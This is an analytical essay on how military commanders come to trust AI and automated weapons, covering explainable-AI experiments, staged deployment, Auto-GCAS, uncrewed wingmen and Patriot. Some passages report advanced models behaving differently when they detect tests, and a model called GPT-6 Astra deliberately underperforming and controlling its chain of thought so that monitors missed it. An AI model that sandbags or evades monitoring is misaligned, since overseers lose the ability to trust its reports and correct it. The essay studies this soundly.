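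Army leaders, meanwhile, received more favorable reports. In 2021 Steckler's squadron won an award as the Army's top aviation battalion, partly for taking teaming further than any other unit. It had been the first to qualify Apache and Shadow crews together at the highest level of aerial gunnery, but only in exercises designed around the Shadow's limits. Officers who admitted problems risked blame for poor leadership, so they reported progress. An official who relied on those reports would have trusted the Shadow far more than the crews did, and with less reason. Better performance brings well-founded trust sooner only if poor performance is reported just as reliably.

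The Army also slowed its own learning by investigating crashes of the Shadow drone almost as thoroughly as helicopter crashes, although the Shadow had no one aboard. Units had to risk crashing the drone to find out what it could do, and the investigations gave them a reason not to try.

### Judging a system that outperforms its judges

Apache crews could judge the Shadow because they knew what good reconnaissance looked like. A commander may have no such standard for an AI that is better than she is. Suppose she and the AI both classify aircraft as friendly or hostile. She is right 80 per cent of the time, the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 100 aircraft, they will disagree on about 23. The AI will be right in roughly 19 of those cases and she in roughly four. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she will correct about four errors and introduce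 about 19.

If the AI improves to 99 per cent, she creates about 25 errors for each one she corrects. The better the AI becomes, the less likely it is to be wrong when she disagrees with it. She may find this hard to accept. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* notes that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts, and armed forces would naturally ask experts to judge a new system.

A commander who cannot follow an AI's reasoning can still check its results, if the truth becomes known afterwards. An amateur chess player cannot follow a grandmaster's reasoning but can see who wins, and after enough games can be confident who is stronger. The commander could do the same with aircraft identification by comparing the AI's answers with flight records.

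Campaign plans are much harder to judge by their results. A commander sees what happened under the plan she chose but not what would have happened under the one she rejected, and she may fight only one campaign. The best available plan might fail, and a poor one might succeed because the enemy blundered. An AI could therefore be far better than any human planner for years without commanders seeing much evidence of it. On tasks like this, improving the AI may do almost nothing to speed up trust.

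A commander may also mistake a system's agreement with her for quality. CNAS's 2026 article warns that a language model might give analysts information that confirms what they already believe about the enemy. An analyst who cannot check the model's reasoning would think it better than one that correctly told her she was wrong. Her trust would grow quickly even though the model's performance had not improved.

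Paul Scharre expects that as machines take over more work, from analysing intelligence to choosing targets, people will be unable to supervise it all and will have to trust the AI. This is closer to forced reliance than to trust, because a commander with no other way to keep up must use the system whether or not she trusts it. Testing before deployment might give her better grounds for trust, but some advanced AI models behave differently when they detect a test, which makes good test results a weaker reason to trust them.

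## Can explanations stand in for experience?

An operator who sees only a system's answers has to wait for failures to learn where it is weak. If the system also showed why it gave each answer, she might learn this from its successes. Suppose a targeting system correctly identifies a rocket launcher in a photograph and highlights the part of the image that led to its answer. If it highlights the tyre tracks behind the launcher and not the launcher, she can infer from one correct answer that the system may fail to recognise a launcher on a paved road.

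Researchers in explainable AI hope that operators could learn from explanations when to rely on a system, after seeing a few cases instead of hundreds. Operators still would not know how often the system fails, which takes a long record to establish, but they would know which situations to worry about.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, planned a programme on explainable AI in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to help users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes work on models that people could understand more easily, interfaces for presenting explanations, and the psychology of what makes an explanation effective. AFCEA, a defence and electronics association, reported that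 the programme's teams were looking at software that supports analysts and at ways to record what unmanned systems had done.

The programme did not settle whether explanations help. *Show me the evidence* (2026) still describes the findings on explanations and reliance as conflicting. Most research in the field does not address the question. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), which the Pentagon helped to fund, gives its main finding in its title.

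### Why this answer, how sure, and when does it fail?

Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed questions a user might want to ask an AI system, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" Answering them requires different kinds of information.

An explanation of a single output gives the reasons for it, for example by highlighting part of an image or describing the features that suggest a launcher.

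A confidence statement gives the chance that an answer is right, such as 63 per cent. An operator can read it in a second, but it is useful only if answers marked 63 per cent are right about 63 per cent of the time. Many AI models do not meet this standard without adjustment.

A description of what a system can and cannot do, such as a note that it works poorly at night, applies to all its answers. Crews can learn it before their first engagement.

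In the Tornado shootdown, an accurate explanation of Patriot's classification would have listed the aircraft's missile-like flight path and missing transponder reply. That might only have made the crew more certain they were facing a missile, when they needed to know how broad the computer's missile criteria were.

### What people do with explanations

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts*, recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school entrance test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In the earlier studies they reviewed, explanations had improved people's accuracy, but the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent and the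 two together 75 per cent. The explanations may have helped simply by persuading people to defer to the more accurate AI, in which case the people were adding nothing.

Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. On the beer reviews, people were 89 per cent accurate without an explanation and 88 per cent accurate with one. Explanations brought no significant improvement on any task.

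Explanations tended to raise participants' accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they lowered it when the AI was wrong. This happened even though participants learned after every question whether they had been right. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes on their own. For the logic questions, the researchers prepared the arguments themselves, including plausible ones for wrong answers. That result therefore shows how persuasive a fluent argument for a wrong answer can be, but not how often a real system would produce one.

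Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80 per cent. Some saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

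The drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in small and medium-sized mazes, but they accepted fewer with it in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided. Written directions such as "left, left, up" took so much effort to follow that they were no better than no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

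Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's output against what they gain from it. If so, over-reliance is partly a design problem, and an explanation that makes checking much easier than doing the task should reduce it.

Explanations are more likely to help with planning problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check than with identifying an object on a radar screen. A route through a maze is right if it never crosses a wall, however the AI found it. A supply route is similar, because a planner can check each bridge on it against the weight of the trucks. Few explanations of a military target give this kind of proof. For example, "long barrel, hot engine" fits a decoy with a heater inside as well as it fits a tank.

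Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation did not significantly affect either comparison.

In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers use AI agents to find new experiments and add them to a running analysis. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, and this time explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). That is some evidence against the earlier result, but the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Explanations could also produce such gains merely by persuading people to accept more advice from an AI that was better than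 they were.

In the 2024 analysis, the relative skill of the person and the AI mattered far more than explanations did. In one experiment, people classified birds with 81 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, and together they reached 90. In another experiment with the same design, the AI was again 73 per cent accurate, but the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, and people working alone managed only 55 per cent. With the AI's help they reached 69, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion. An operator may therefore gain more from practising identification than from reading the AI's explanations.

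### Recent evidence closer to military work

In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with some background in AI to review 20 alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. Fourteen of the alerts were correct and six were wrong. A third of the participants saw no explanation, a third had a dashboard of charts, and a third could question a chatbot that drew on the same evidence.

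| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first judgement when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but only to slightly above the 70 per cent that people would have scored by accepting all 20 of the system's verdicts. The explanations also made people much more likely to abandon a correct judgement for a wrong one. The chatbot had this effect more than the dashboard did, although participants rated it as slightly more useful.

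Other recent work finds the same weakness in written explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with them (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent). Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could not verify an answer. Most explanations made them more willing to accept it, whether or not it was right. Only a "dual" explanation, presumably one that argues both for and against the answer, helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

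Links to evidence may also help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources and visible inconsistencies were associated with less over-reliance. Like the wall in the maze, an inconsistency helps by giving people a mistake they can see.

Evidence from soldiers is scarcer. The West Point cadets saw a one-line description of how well tested their adviser was, but no reasons for its individual answers. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. They also say that the designs that work best make people check the answer for themselves.

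### Ten seconds to decide

Suppose an operator has ten seconds to decide whether to fire, and the system's explanation takes thirty seconds to check. Of every 100 objects the system labels hostile, 90 are hostile and ten are friendly. A full check would expose eight of the ten mistakes.

The commander cannot finish the check in time. If she accepts every answer, she fires on all ten friendly aircraft, as she would have with no explanation. If she reads as much as she can, and the flaw is equally likely to be anywhere in the explanation, she finds it in a third of the eight cases where the explanation contains one, which prevents two or three mistakes. If the designers put the most doubtful step first, she might prevent all eight. If she refuses to fire until she has finished checking, she lets 90 hostile objects through.

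A commander reviewing a list of targets can choose which ones to spend time on, even if the average time per target is the same. Suppose two of the 12 targets on a list are wrong, and she has two minutes, enough to check four explanations. If she picks four at random, she will examine an average of 0.67 of the two wrong targets. If she checks the four with the lowest confidence scores, and both wrong targets are among them, she will examine both. Confidence scores and explanations therefore work better together here, provided that the system tends to be unsure when it is wrong.

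Explanations could be even more useful before the fighting starts. At thirty seconds each, an instructor could read 200 explanations from exercises in an hour and 40 minutes. If she knew which answers had been wrong, she might notice that most of the errors involved descending aircraft. Her crews could then learn a rule that takes a second to apply. Explanations might therefore replace some of the experience that crews would otherwise need, although somebody still has to run the exercises and check which answers were right.

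### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

The instructor's rule will be reliable only if the explanations describe how the system reached its answers, a property researchers call faithfulness. Faithfulness matters less for checking a single answer, since a route out of a maze is right or wrong regardless of how the AI found it, but it matters a great deal for predicting the next answer. If the system highlights the launcher but relied on the tyre tracks, the operator will trust it on a paved road, where there are no tracks and it fails.

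Many explanations, including Bansal and colleagues' highlighted words, come from a separate method that people apply after the model has answered. Large language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. Palod and colleagues point to evidence that this text is not a faithful account of the model's computations, even though it looks like a direct record of them.

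More capable models do not necessarily produce more informative written reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, it deliberately performed badly without the monitors detecting it. Gizmodo reports that the model's safety documentation described a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, and that OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper calling this way of monitoring AI behaviour "fragile".

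OpenAI's findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The company also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in the model's reasoning. Detecting a model's misbehavior is also a different task from having a model explain a target to an officer. Still, a model that can control what it writes about its reasoning could give an officer reasons other than the ones that led to its output.

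Explanations may become an even poorer substitute for experience as AI advances. Astra reportedly uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly and so can do more of its work without producing written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

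### Who needs the explanation?

Plummer suspects that explainability mainly serves lawyers and officials. He argues that if they define trustworthy AI, the resulting investments will do more to ensure that "someone can be reasonably blamed" than to help win wars. His own criteria for a system include whether it reduces mental load, but not whether it can explain its reasons. He accepts that explainability is an important goal, but wants it to support the operators' standard rather than compete with it.

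The experiments give him some support. A paragraph of reasons adds to an operator's mental load, and she may not have time to check it. A Pentagon requirement to explain every output could slow the fielding of useful systems and make operators more confident in wrong answers.

Jeff Druce, a scientist at Charles River Analytics, thinks operators need explanations. According to JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025), a summary of a defence podcast, his team built AI agents that performed well in some situations and poorly in others, then tested whether explanations helped people decide when to use them. He reports that people given explanations understood the agents better, deployed them more appropriately and trusted them more, all by statistically significant margins. This is the right kind of test because it measures whether people learned where the system was weak. But the account comes from the developer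 and gives no figures, so it is hard to know how large the benefit was.

Druce also mentions a game of Go in which a Google DeepMind program made a move that no expert understood at the time but that proved critical to its victory. He takes this as a reason to want explanations, since a commander would struggle to trust such a move in war. But the example also shows a drawback of requiring them, because a commander who accepted only plans she understood would have rejected that move.

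In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue for explainability without relying on operators to read anything during an engagement. They agree that recommendations are difficult to verify under time pressure. They want the Pentagon to name an individual accountable for each engagement and to keep readable records of the AI's reasoning for later audit. They also want it to consider requiring suppliers to provide faithful reasoning records and declare any limits on how far people can interpret their systems. Crews would then at least know not to depend on records that a supplier had declared unreliable, which answers part of Plummer's complaint, although the memo is not a reply to him.

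Operators also benefit when investigators can explain a failure. When the Air Force restricted Patriot in 2003, nobody could quickly say why it was misidentifying aircraft. A faithful record of each classification might have let investigators find the overly broad missile criteria within days. The Air Force could then have restricted only shots at suspected anti-radiation missiles and left crews free to defend troops against ballistic missiles.

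## Can staged deployment and testing shorten the wait?

Staged deployment usually gives an armed force an option between banning a weapon and giving it full authority. The force expands the weapon's authority in steps, moving to the next only when the weapon's record is good enough. Crews can then gain experience with the weapon before it can do much harm, and the force can start collecting evidence long before anyone would let the weapon fire.

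### From silent running to full authority

Suppose an air-defence unit receives new software that identifies aircraft as friendly or hostile. At first the software processes the same radar data as the crew and records its answers, but nobody sees them until analysts compare them with flight records. If the unit tracks 500 friendly aircraft a week, it will have 3,000 answers in six weeks, whereas 3,000 engagements might take decades. Analysts can use the answers to estimate how often the software would call a friendly aircraft hostile, but in peacetime they learn almost nothing about how often it would miss an enemy, because there are no enemies to track. If the mistakes cluster in one situation, such as aircraft descending to land, the developers should fix the problem before anyone relies on the software.

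In the next stage, the software advises the crew. Crew members give their own answer before they see the software's, and supervisors plant some wrong software answers to see how many the crew accept. This tests the crew and software together, since the pair can do worse than either alone. If the crew accept most of the planted errors, the software should go back to running silently while the crew retrain.

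The software then proposes engagements and carries them out only if an operator authorises them. The unit learns whether operators have time to check each proposal and whether they use that time. An operator who approves all proposals within two seconds is not checking them. CSET quotes a researcher's view that a semi-automatic weapon with badly trained staff is in effect fully automatic. A unit whose operators don't check proposals should return to the advisory step.

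After that, the software acts unless someone stops it. Suppose it made 1,000 proposals in exercises at the previous step, 12 of them wrong, and operators refused nine of the 12, so three mistakes got through. Operators now have less time to step in, because the weapon no longer waits for their consent. If they stop only four of the 12 mistakes, eight get through, even though the software is no worse. The force should therefore rehearse this step with simulated shots, and go back to requiring consent if operators stop too few mistakes.

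Finally, the force extends use to a new region, enemy or type of target. A good record over an empty desert is weak evidence of how the software will perform on a crowded coast, so it should run silently on the coast while keeping its authority in the desert. It should also run silently after a major update or when the enemy introduces a new decoy.

Before staged deployment starts, the force should set how many mistakes will send a system back a step, and this limit is easy to get wrong. Suppose a unit can accept software that misidentifies one friendly aircraft in 2,000, and it tracks 2,000 friendly aircraft a month. If a single mistake sends the software back, acceptable software will go back in 63 per cent of months and may never advance. If the limit is four mistakes in a month, acceptable software will go back in only 2 per cent of months, while software that errs five times as often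 will go back in 73 per cent. Someone should still investigate every mistake, because even one may reveal a fault that an enemy could exploit.

### The F-16 that pulls itself up

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is a rare case of military automation that takes control from a person and has a published record of how its users came to trust it. It uses navigation data and a digital terrain map to predict whether the jet is about to hit the ground and, if so, steers the jet away. The pilot can override it but does not have to trigger it, so it works even if she has passed out.

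Engineers were working on the system by 1983, and pilots resisted it fiercely despite the lives it might save, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), slides published by ASASI, a society of air-safety investigators. The Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that testing ended in autumn 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. If those fly-ups were independent and resembled real emergencies, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below about 1 in 560.

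Richardson, Truong and colleagues report in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* that active-duty F-16 units began using Auto-GCAS routinely in 2014. Its first credited save, of an F-16 over Syria, became public in February 2015. By 2016 the Air Force had installed it on more than 600 F-16s, and the system had saved four pilots. Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored page, says it had saved ten pilots in nine jets by August 2020.

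More than 30 years passed between the early work and routine use, but distrust accounts for only part of that delay. The engineers had to make the system work, and only jets with suitable digital computers could run it. The Air Force also wanted a financial case, which a researcher named Mapes supplied by calculating that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft. About four years passed between the end of testing and routine use.

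Pilots accepted Auto-GCAS fairly quickly once they had it. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of their field study and found that the pilots generally liked the system and trusted it appropriately. The pilots kept a healthy scepticism, tended to blame faults on hardware, and took reports of lives saved as evidence that the system worked. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a planned four-year programme that included a large survey and interviews at bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. The finding that pilots trusted the system appropriately deserves some caution because it rests on interviews and the research team included a scientist from the Air Force's own laboratory.

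Very few of these pilots can have seen the system save anyone. If 600 jets carried it for six years and it saved nine people, a single jet would average one save every 400 years. Pilots learned about the saves from colleagues and official reports, but on every flight they could see whether the system activated when they were in no danger. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) found that test pilots' trust depended on the system rarely activating without need, on its using manoeuvres they recognised, and on training that demonstrated its reliability.

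A similar division might work for weapons. Air-defence crews could learn from their daily watches whether a system targets friendly aircraft, and rely on testers for evidence that it can hit an enemy missile.

The developers also worked to win trust. According to ASASI's slides, interviews and surveys of pilots, a transparent design, and repeated revisions helped. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) studied the system's development and attribute its success partly to engineers and test pilots seeing the problem the same way. They think the testing helped people calibrate their trust as well as accept the system.

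Auto-GCAS has advantages that a weapon lacks. Its job is narrow, its rules are fixed, and no adversary is trying to deceive it. An unnecessary activation annoys the pilot and may spoil a manoeuvre, but a weapon that fires unnecessarily may kill someone. Even so, Ho and colleagues found that a display cue warning of an imminent activation might have the unplanned effect of changing how pilots flew on operations. For example, a pilot might use the cue to judge how low she could go.

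### Dogfights with a safety pilot aboard

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme used dogfighting to study how pilots come to trust AI. In August 2020 an AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five rounds to nil in a simulator. The programme then moved to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. AI first flew the jet in December 2022 and fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023.

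DARPA announced those dogfights in April 2024 but did not say who won. It described a gradual build-up in which the AI began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and then flew nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet of the other jet. The team changed over 100,000 lines of software across 21 flights. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

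Test pilots sat through a dogfight under the AI's control about nine months after it first flew the jet. That is fast, but they were specialists who could take over at any moment. A commander who sends an aircraft beyond radio range gives up that option, so she needs more confidence in the AI than the test pilots did.

The programme also measured trust by watching what pilots did. In jets run by the University of Iowa, it gave pilots a battle-management task while their aircraft manoeuvred, and recorded how often they looked up to check on the flying. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026), a later experiment, treats the same problem as one of how pilots divide their attention between the automation and everything else. A pilot who watches constantly gains little from the AI, while one who never looks up cannot catch its mistakes. Measuring where pilots look is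 better than asking how much they trust the system, because it records reliance directly.

### Uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force is introducing AI in stages at a larger scale with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet-powered drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. It has set up an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada to work out how to use the drones. General Atomics' YFQ-42A began flight tests in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). The Air Force ran hands-on sorties with Anduril's drone in April 2026 and awarded production contracts for both in June.

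In July 2026 Anduril's drone fired an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. According to DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), an official release, the drone first carried inert weapons so that engineers could check its handling. They then tested its data link with the weapon and confirmed in simulation that the drone carried out an operator's commands precisely.

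More tests followed in the autumn. *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) reported in October that an F-22 pilot had controlled Anduril's drone from the cockpit for the first time. General Atomics' drone fired its first missile in November, after similar preparation (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). Both types were due to join their first large exercise, Emerald Flag, in December (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the exercise as a new chance to test how the drones work with crewed aircraft.

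The Air Force says a human will always decide whether to release a weapon, so it plans to stop at the consent step. But General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said the tests show that the drones can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". The pilot's consent controls less if those parameters are wide or if she knows little when she sets them.

One weakness is that the Air Force ordered both drones into production before either had fired a missile. General Atomics' first shot came five months after its contract. A test is a poor reason to hold back a weapon that the force has already committed to buying. The Air Force can still limit what the drones are allowed to do, and it may have had good reasons to start production early. The live shots are also weak evidence of reliability, because one success rules out only a failure rate above 95 per cent,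 at 95 per cent confidence.

Anduril's drone went from first flight to first missile in about nine months, but that does not show whether ordinary fighter pilots would rely on it. A single bad drone could make pilots distrust all the others. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) reports an experiment in which experienced pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, which suggests that this loss of trust is avoidable. If so, a squadron could hold back one faulty drone and keep flying the rest.

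### Aegis and Patriot

The Navy's Aegis, the air-defence system on its cruisers and destroyers, offers a useful comparison with the Army's Patriot, because the two automate almost the same things. CSET, in its 2024 study, compared their functions:

| Task | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a track by hand | Yes | Yes |
| Identify a track automatically | Yes | Yes |
| Pick out threats for a human to engage | Yes | Yes |
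| Fire unless a human stops it | Yes | Yes |

The services used this automation very differently. Army guidance from 2002 told Patriot crews to fight in automatic engagement mode by default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be faulty and tells crews to have as many aircraft as possible look at a doubtful contact.

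Aegis also lets a crew hand over authority in small pieces. They can have the computer interrogate every aircraft in one area, or remove false tracks caused by weather, while they still do the identification themselves. Staged deployment needs this kind of design, because a weapon with only a few broad modes forces a commander to give up a lot of authority at once.

It is less clear that the Navy's approach is safer. Under the same 1991 manual, if time is short and the contact does not give the right reply, the crew must assume it is an enemy. A crew following that rule might well have fired on the Tornado. The crew of the *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, disregarded a correct identification, and another Aegis cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down an American F/A-18 a month after CSET's study appeared. The study does not compare error rates, and ships and land batteries work in different conditions.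 But the study does show that two services with similar machines can train their crews to rely on them to very different degrees, so how soon crews rely on a weapon is partly a matter of policy.

### Borrowing trust from a certificate

A pilot who moves to a new type of aircraft relies on the test pilots who flew it and the officials who certified it, and uses her own training to learn how it handles. If commanders could do the same with AI weapons, they would not each need years of personal experience. The F-16 pilots who trusted Auto-GCAS without ever needing it based their trust largely on the work of testers and certifiers.

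A commander can reasonably rely on other people's testing if they have tried the version she will use in conditions like hers, they are free to report bad results, and those results reach her. The Army failed to meet the last condition with Patriot, whose crews never learned of the classification errors found in its tests.

Boeing made similar mistakes with its 737 Max airliner. It added software called MCAS to help keep the aircraft stable but did not explain the change well to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. CSET cites American investigators' finding that pilots had not responded to the software's unintended activations as Boeing had assumed when it classified the hazard. The pilots had trusted an aircraft whose certification depended on a guess about their own behavior. Testers of a weapon that relies on human intervention should therefore test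 ordinary crews along with the machine.

A certificate for an AI weapon would also need to be narrower than one for an aircraft. It might cover one software version, certain target types and a named region, and lapse when any of these changed. A commander could then quickly see whether it covered her planned use. Frequent updates would make certification expensive, unless developers kept the safety-critical parts unchanged.

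Relying on other people's testing works best when the operator has little to do. An F-16 pilot needs no skill to benefit from the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS), so she only needs to know that it works. An operator who has to catch a weapon's mistakes also needs to know what those mistakes look like and when to expect them. She can learn the error rate from a certificate, but she still has to practise recognising the errors.

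Experience with one system can also lead people to trust another too much. CSET cites research in which drivers who first used a more capable driving system carried their trust over to other systems that might be less capable. Similarly, an officer who has flown with an excellent drone might give its successor more authority than its tests justify.

### When a good record misleads

Staged deployment can go wrong because success at one stage can make people less attentive at the next. Once a system no longer has to ask permission and acts unless stopped, people can stop watching it. In 2016 Tesla's president tested its Autopilot, which steers a car while the driver supervises, and reported getting so comfortable that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls. The first fatal American crash involving Autopilot happened soon afterwards. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored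 several alerts. American regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a part. A system's record under close supervision is a poor guide to how well people will supervise it once they rely on it.

A second objection is that the early stages do not resemble war. Silent running in peacetime involves no jamming or decoys, and an exercise includes only the tricks its planners thought of. This is a strong reason not to move a system straight from a quiet area to a major war, but a weak reason to skip the stages, since a force that did so would fight the same war with less information. Exercises can resemble war more closely if the people playing the enemy have the time and freedom to look for the software's faults.

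Simulator training has a similar problem, because it rarely covers the extreme cases in which a person most needs to take over. The worst failures often combine several faults in a way nobody has rehearsed. In 2009, ice caused conflicting speed readings on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew then stalled the aircraft, a rare event on such a heavily automated airliner, and it crashed into the Atlantic while the stall warning sounded. CSET notes that automation makes emergencies rarer, which may leave pilots less able to handle them. Crews of automated weapons could lose their skills in the same way unless they regularly operate the weapons by hand.

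The most damaging objection is that Patriot also moved to automatic use in stages, from a ban in 1984 to the default by 2002. To the people involved, the weapon probably seemed to be earning more authority. But the Army extended its use from skies with few friendly aircraft to skies full of them without first checking its record in those conditions, and no rule required the Army to return Patriot to an earlier stage when tests revealed misclassifications. Staged deployment is of little use unless someone has the power to refuse the next stage.

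### Would less testing be quicker?

Testing delays weapons, sometimes for years. The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter for reconnaissance and targeting, began as a response to an urgent request in 2011. Steckler reports that the Navy awarded a $262 million contract in 2012 and that the aircraft flew a year later but was not cleared for operations until 2019, seven years after the contract. Accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and the Navy decided to retire it in 2024, about five years after it was cleared.

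Fire Scout could support either side of the argument. Putting the aircraft into service in 2014 might have shown the Navy sooner that it was disappointing. But the accidents came after years of testing, so an earlier version would probably have had at least as many. The seven years also included development work, and Steckler does not say how much of the delay the testing caused.

The THAAD missile-defence system is stronger evidence that rushing a weapon can delay it. Lockheed won the contract in 1992 and began testing in 1995, but the system failed for years. The company told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The Army did not field the first system until 2008. The Switchblade, an expendable attack drone, performed poorly in Ukraine. Steckler attributes this to limited initial testing, which left the drone unprepared for sophisticated jamming.

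Even so, the Pentagon decided in May 2025 to cut the staff of its operational testing office by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent. The office oversees the services' field trials and reports on them independently. Two of its former directors argued that the cuts risk giving troops "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". They might be expected to defend the kind of work they once ran, but their warning fits what happened to the Switchblade.

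Whether less testing saves time depends on how much delay a failure would cause. Suppose that skipping a year of tests delivers a weapon a year sooner, but that a serious accident would lead to ten years of restrictions. Skipping the tests saves time on average only if it raises the chance of such an accident by less than ten percentage points. Ten years is plausible, since the restrictions on Patriot lasted even longer. For a cheap drone that soldiers could replace within a month, skipping the tests would save time even if a failure were certain. Ukraine used to take between one and two years to approve unmanned systems and now takes as little as two weeks. That makes sense for such drones but would be reckless for a missile battery near an airport.

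The cuts could also make it harder for commanders to trust a weapon on the strength of official tests. The services will still run trials, but they also buy the weapons, and the Army's glowing reports on the Shadow show how a service can mislead itself about a programme it wants to succeed. A commander who doubts the official results has to either wait for other units to try the weapon in combat or try it herself. The cuts may therefore get weapons to units sooner but lengthen the time before commanders have good reason to rely on them.

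## How quickly have commanders come to rely on AI in recent wars?

In two recent wars, armed forces that badly wanted what AI offers relied on it without waiting for a track record long enough to establish its reliability statistically. Ukrainian soldiers fly cheap drones, some with AI guidance, against the Russian invasion. In the 2026 war with Iran, American staff used AI software to choose targets and plan strikes.

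### Weapons that soldiers can throw away

Ukraine has put speed ahead of thorough testing, approving some uncrewed systems in as little as two weeks instead of the year or more it once took. When Steckler asked a Ukrainian soldier about the risk that new equipment would fail at the front, the soldier said they did not care about that at all: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

Relying on AI makes sense when a failure means losing little more than the weapon. Most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000, and a company called The Fourth Law supplies AI guidance modules for $300 each. Steckler cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

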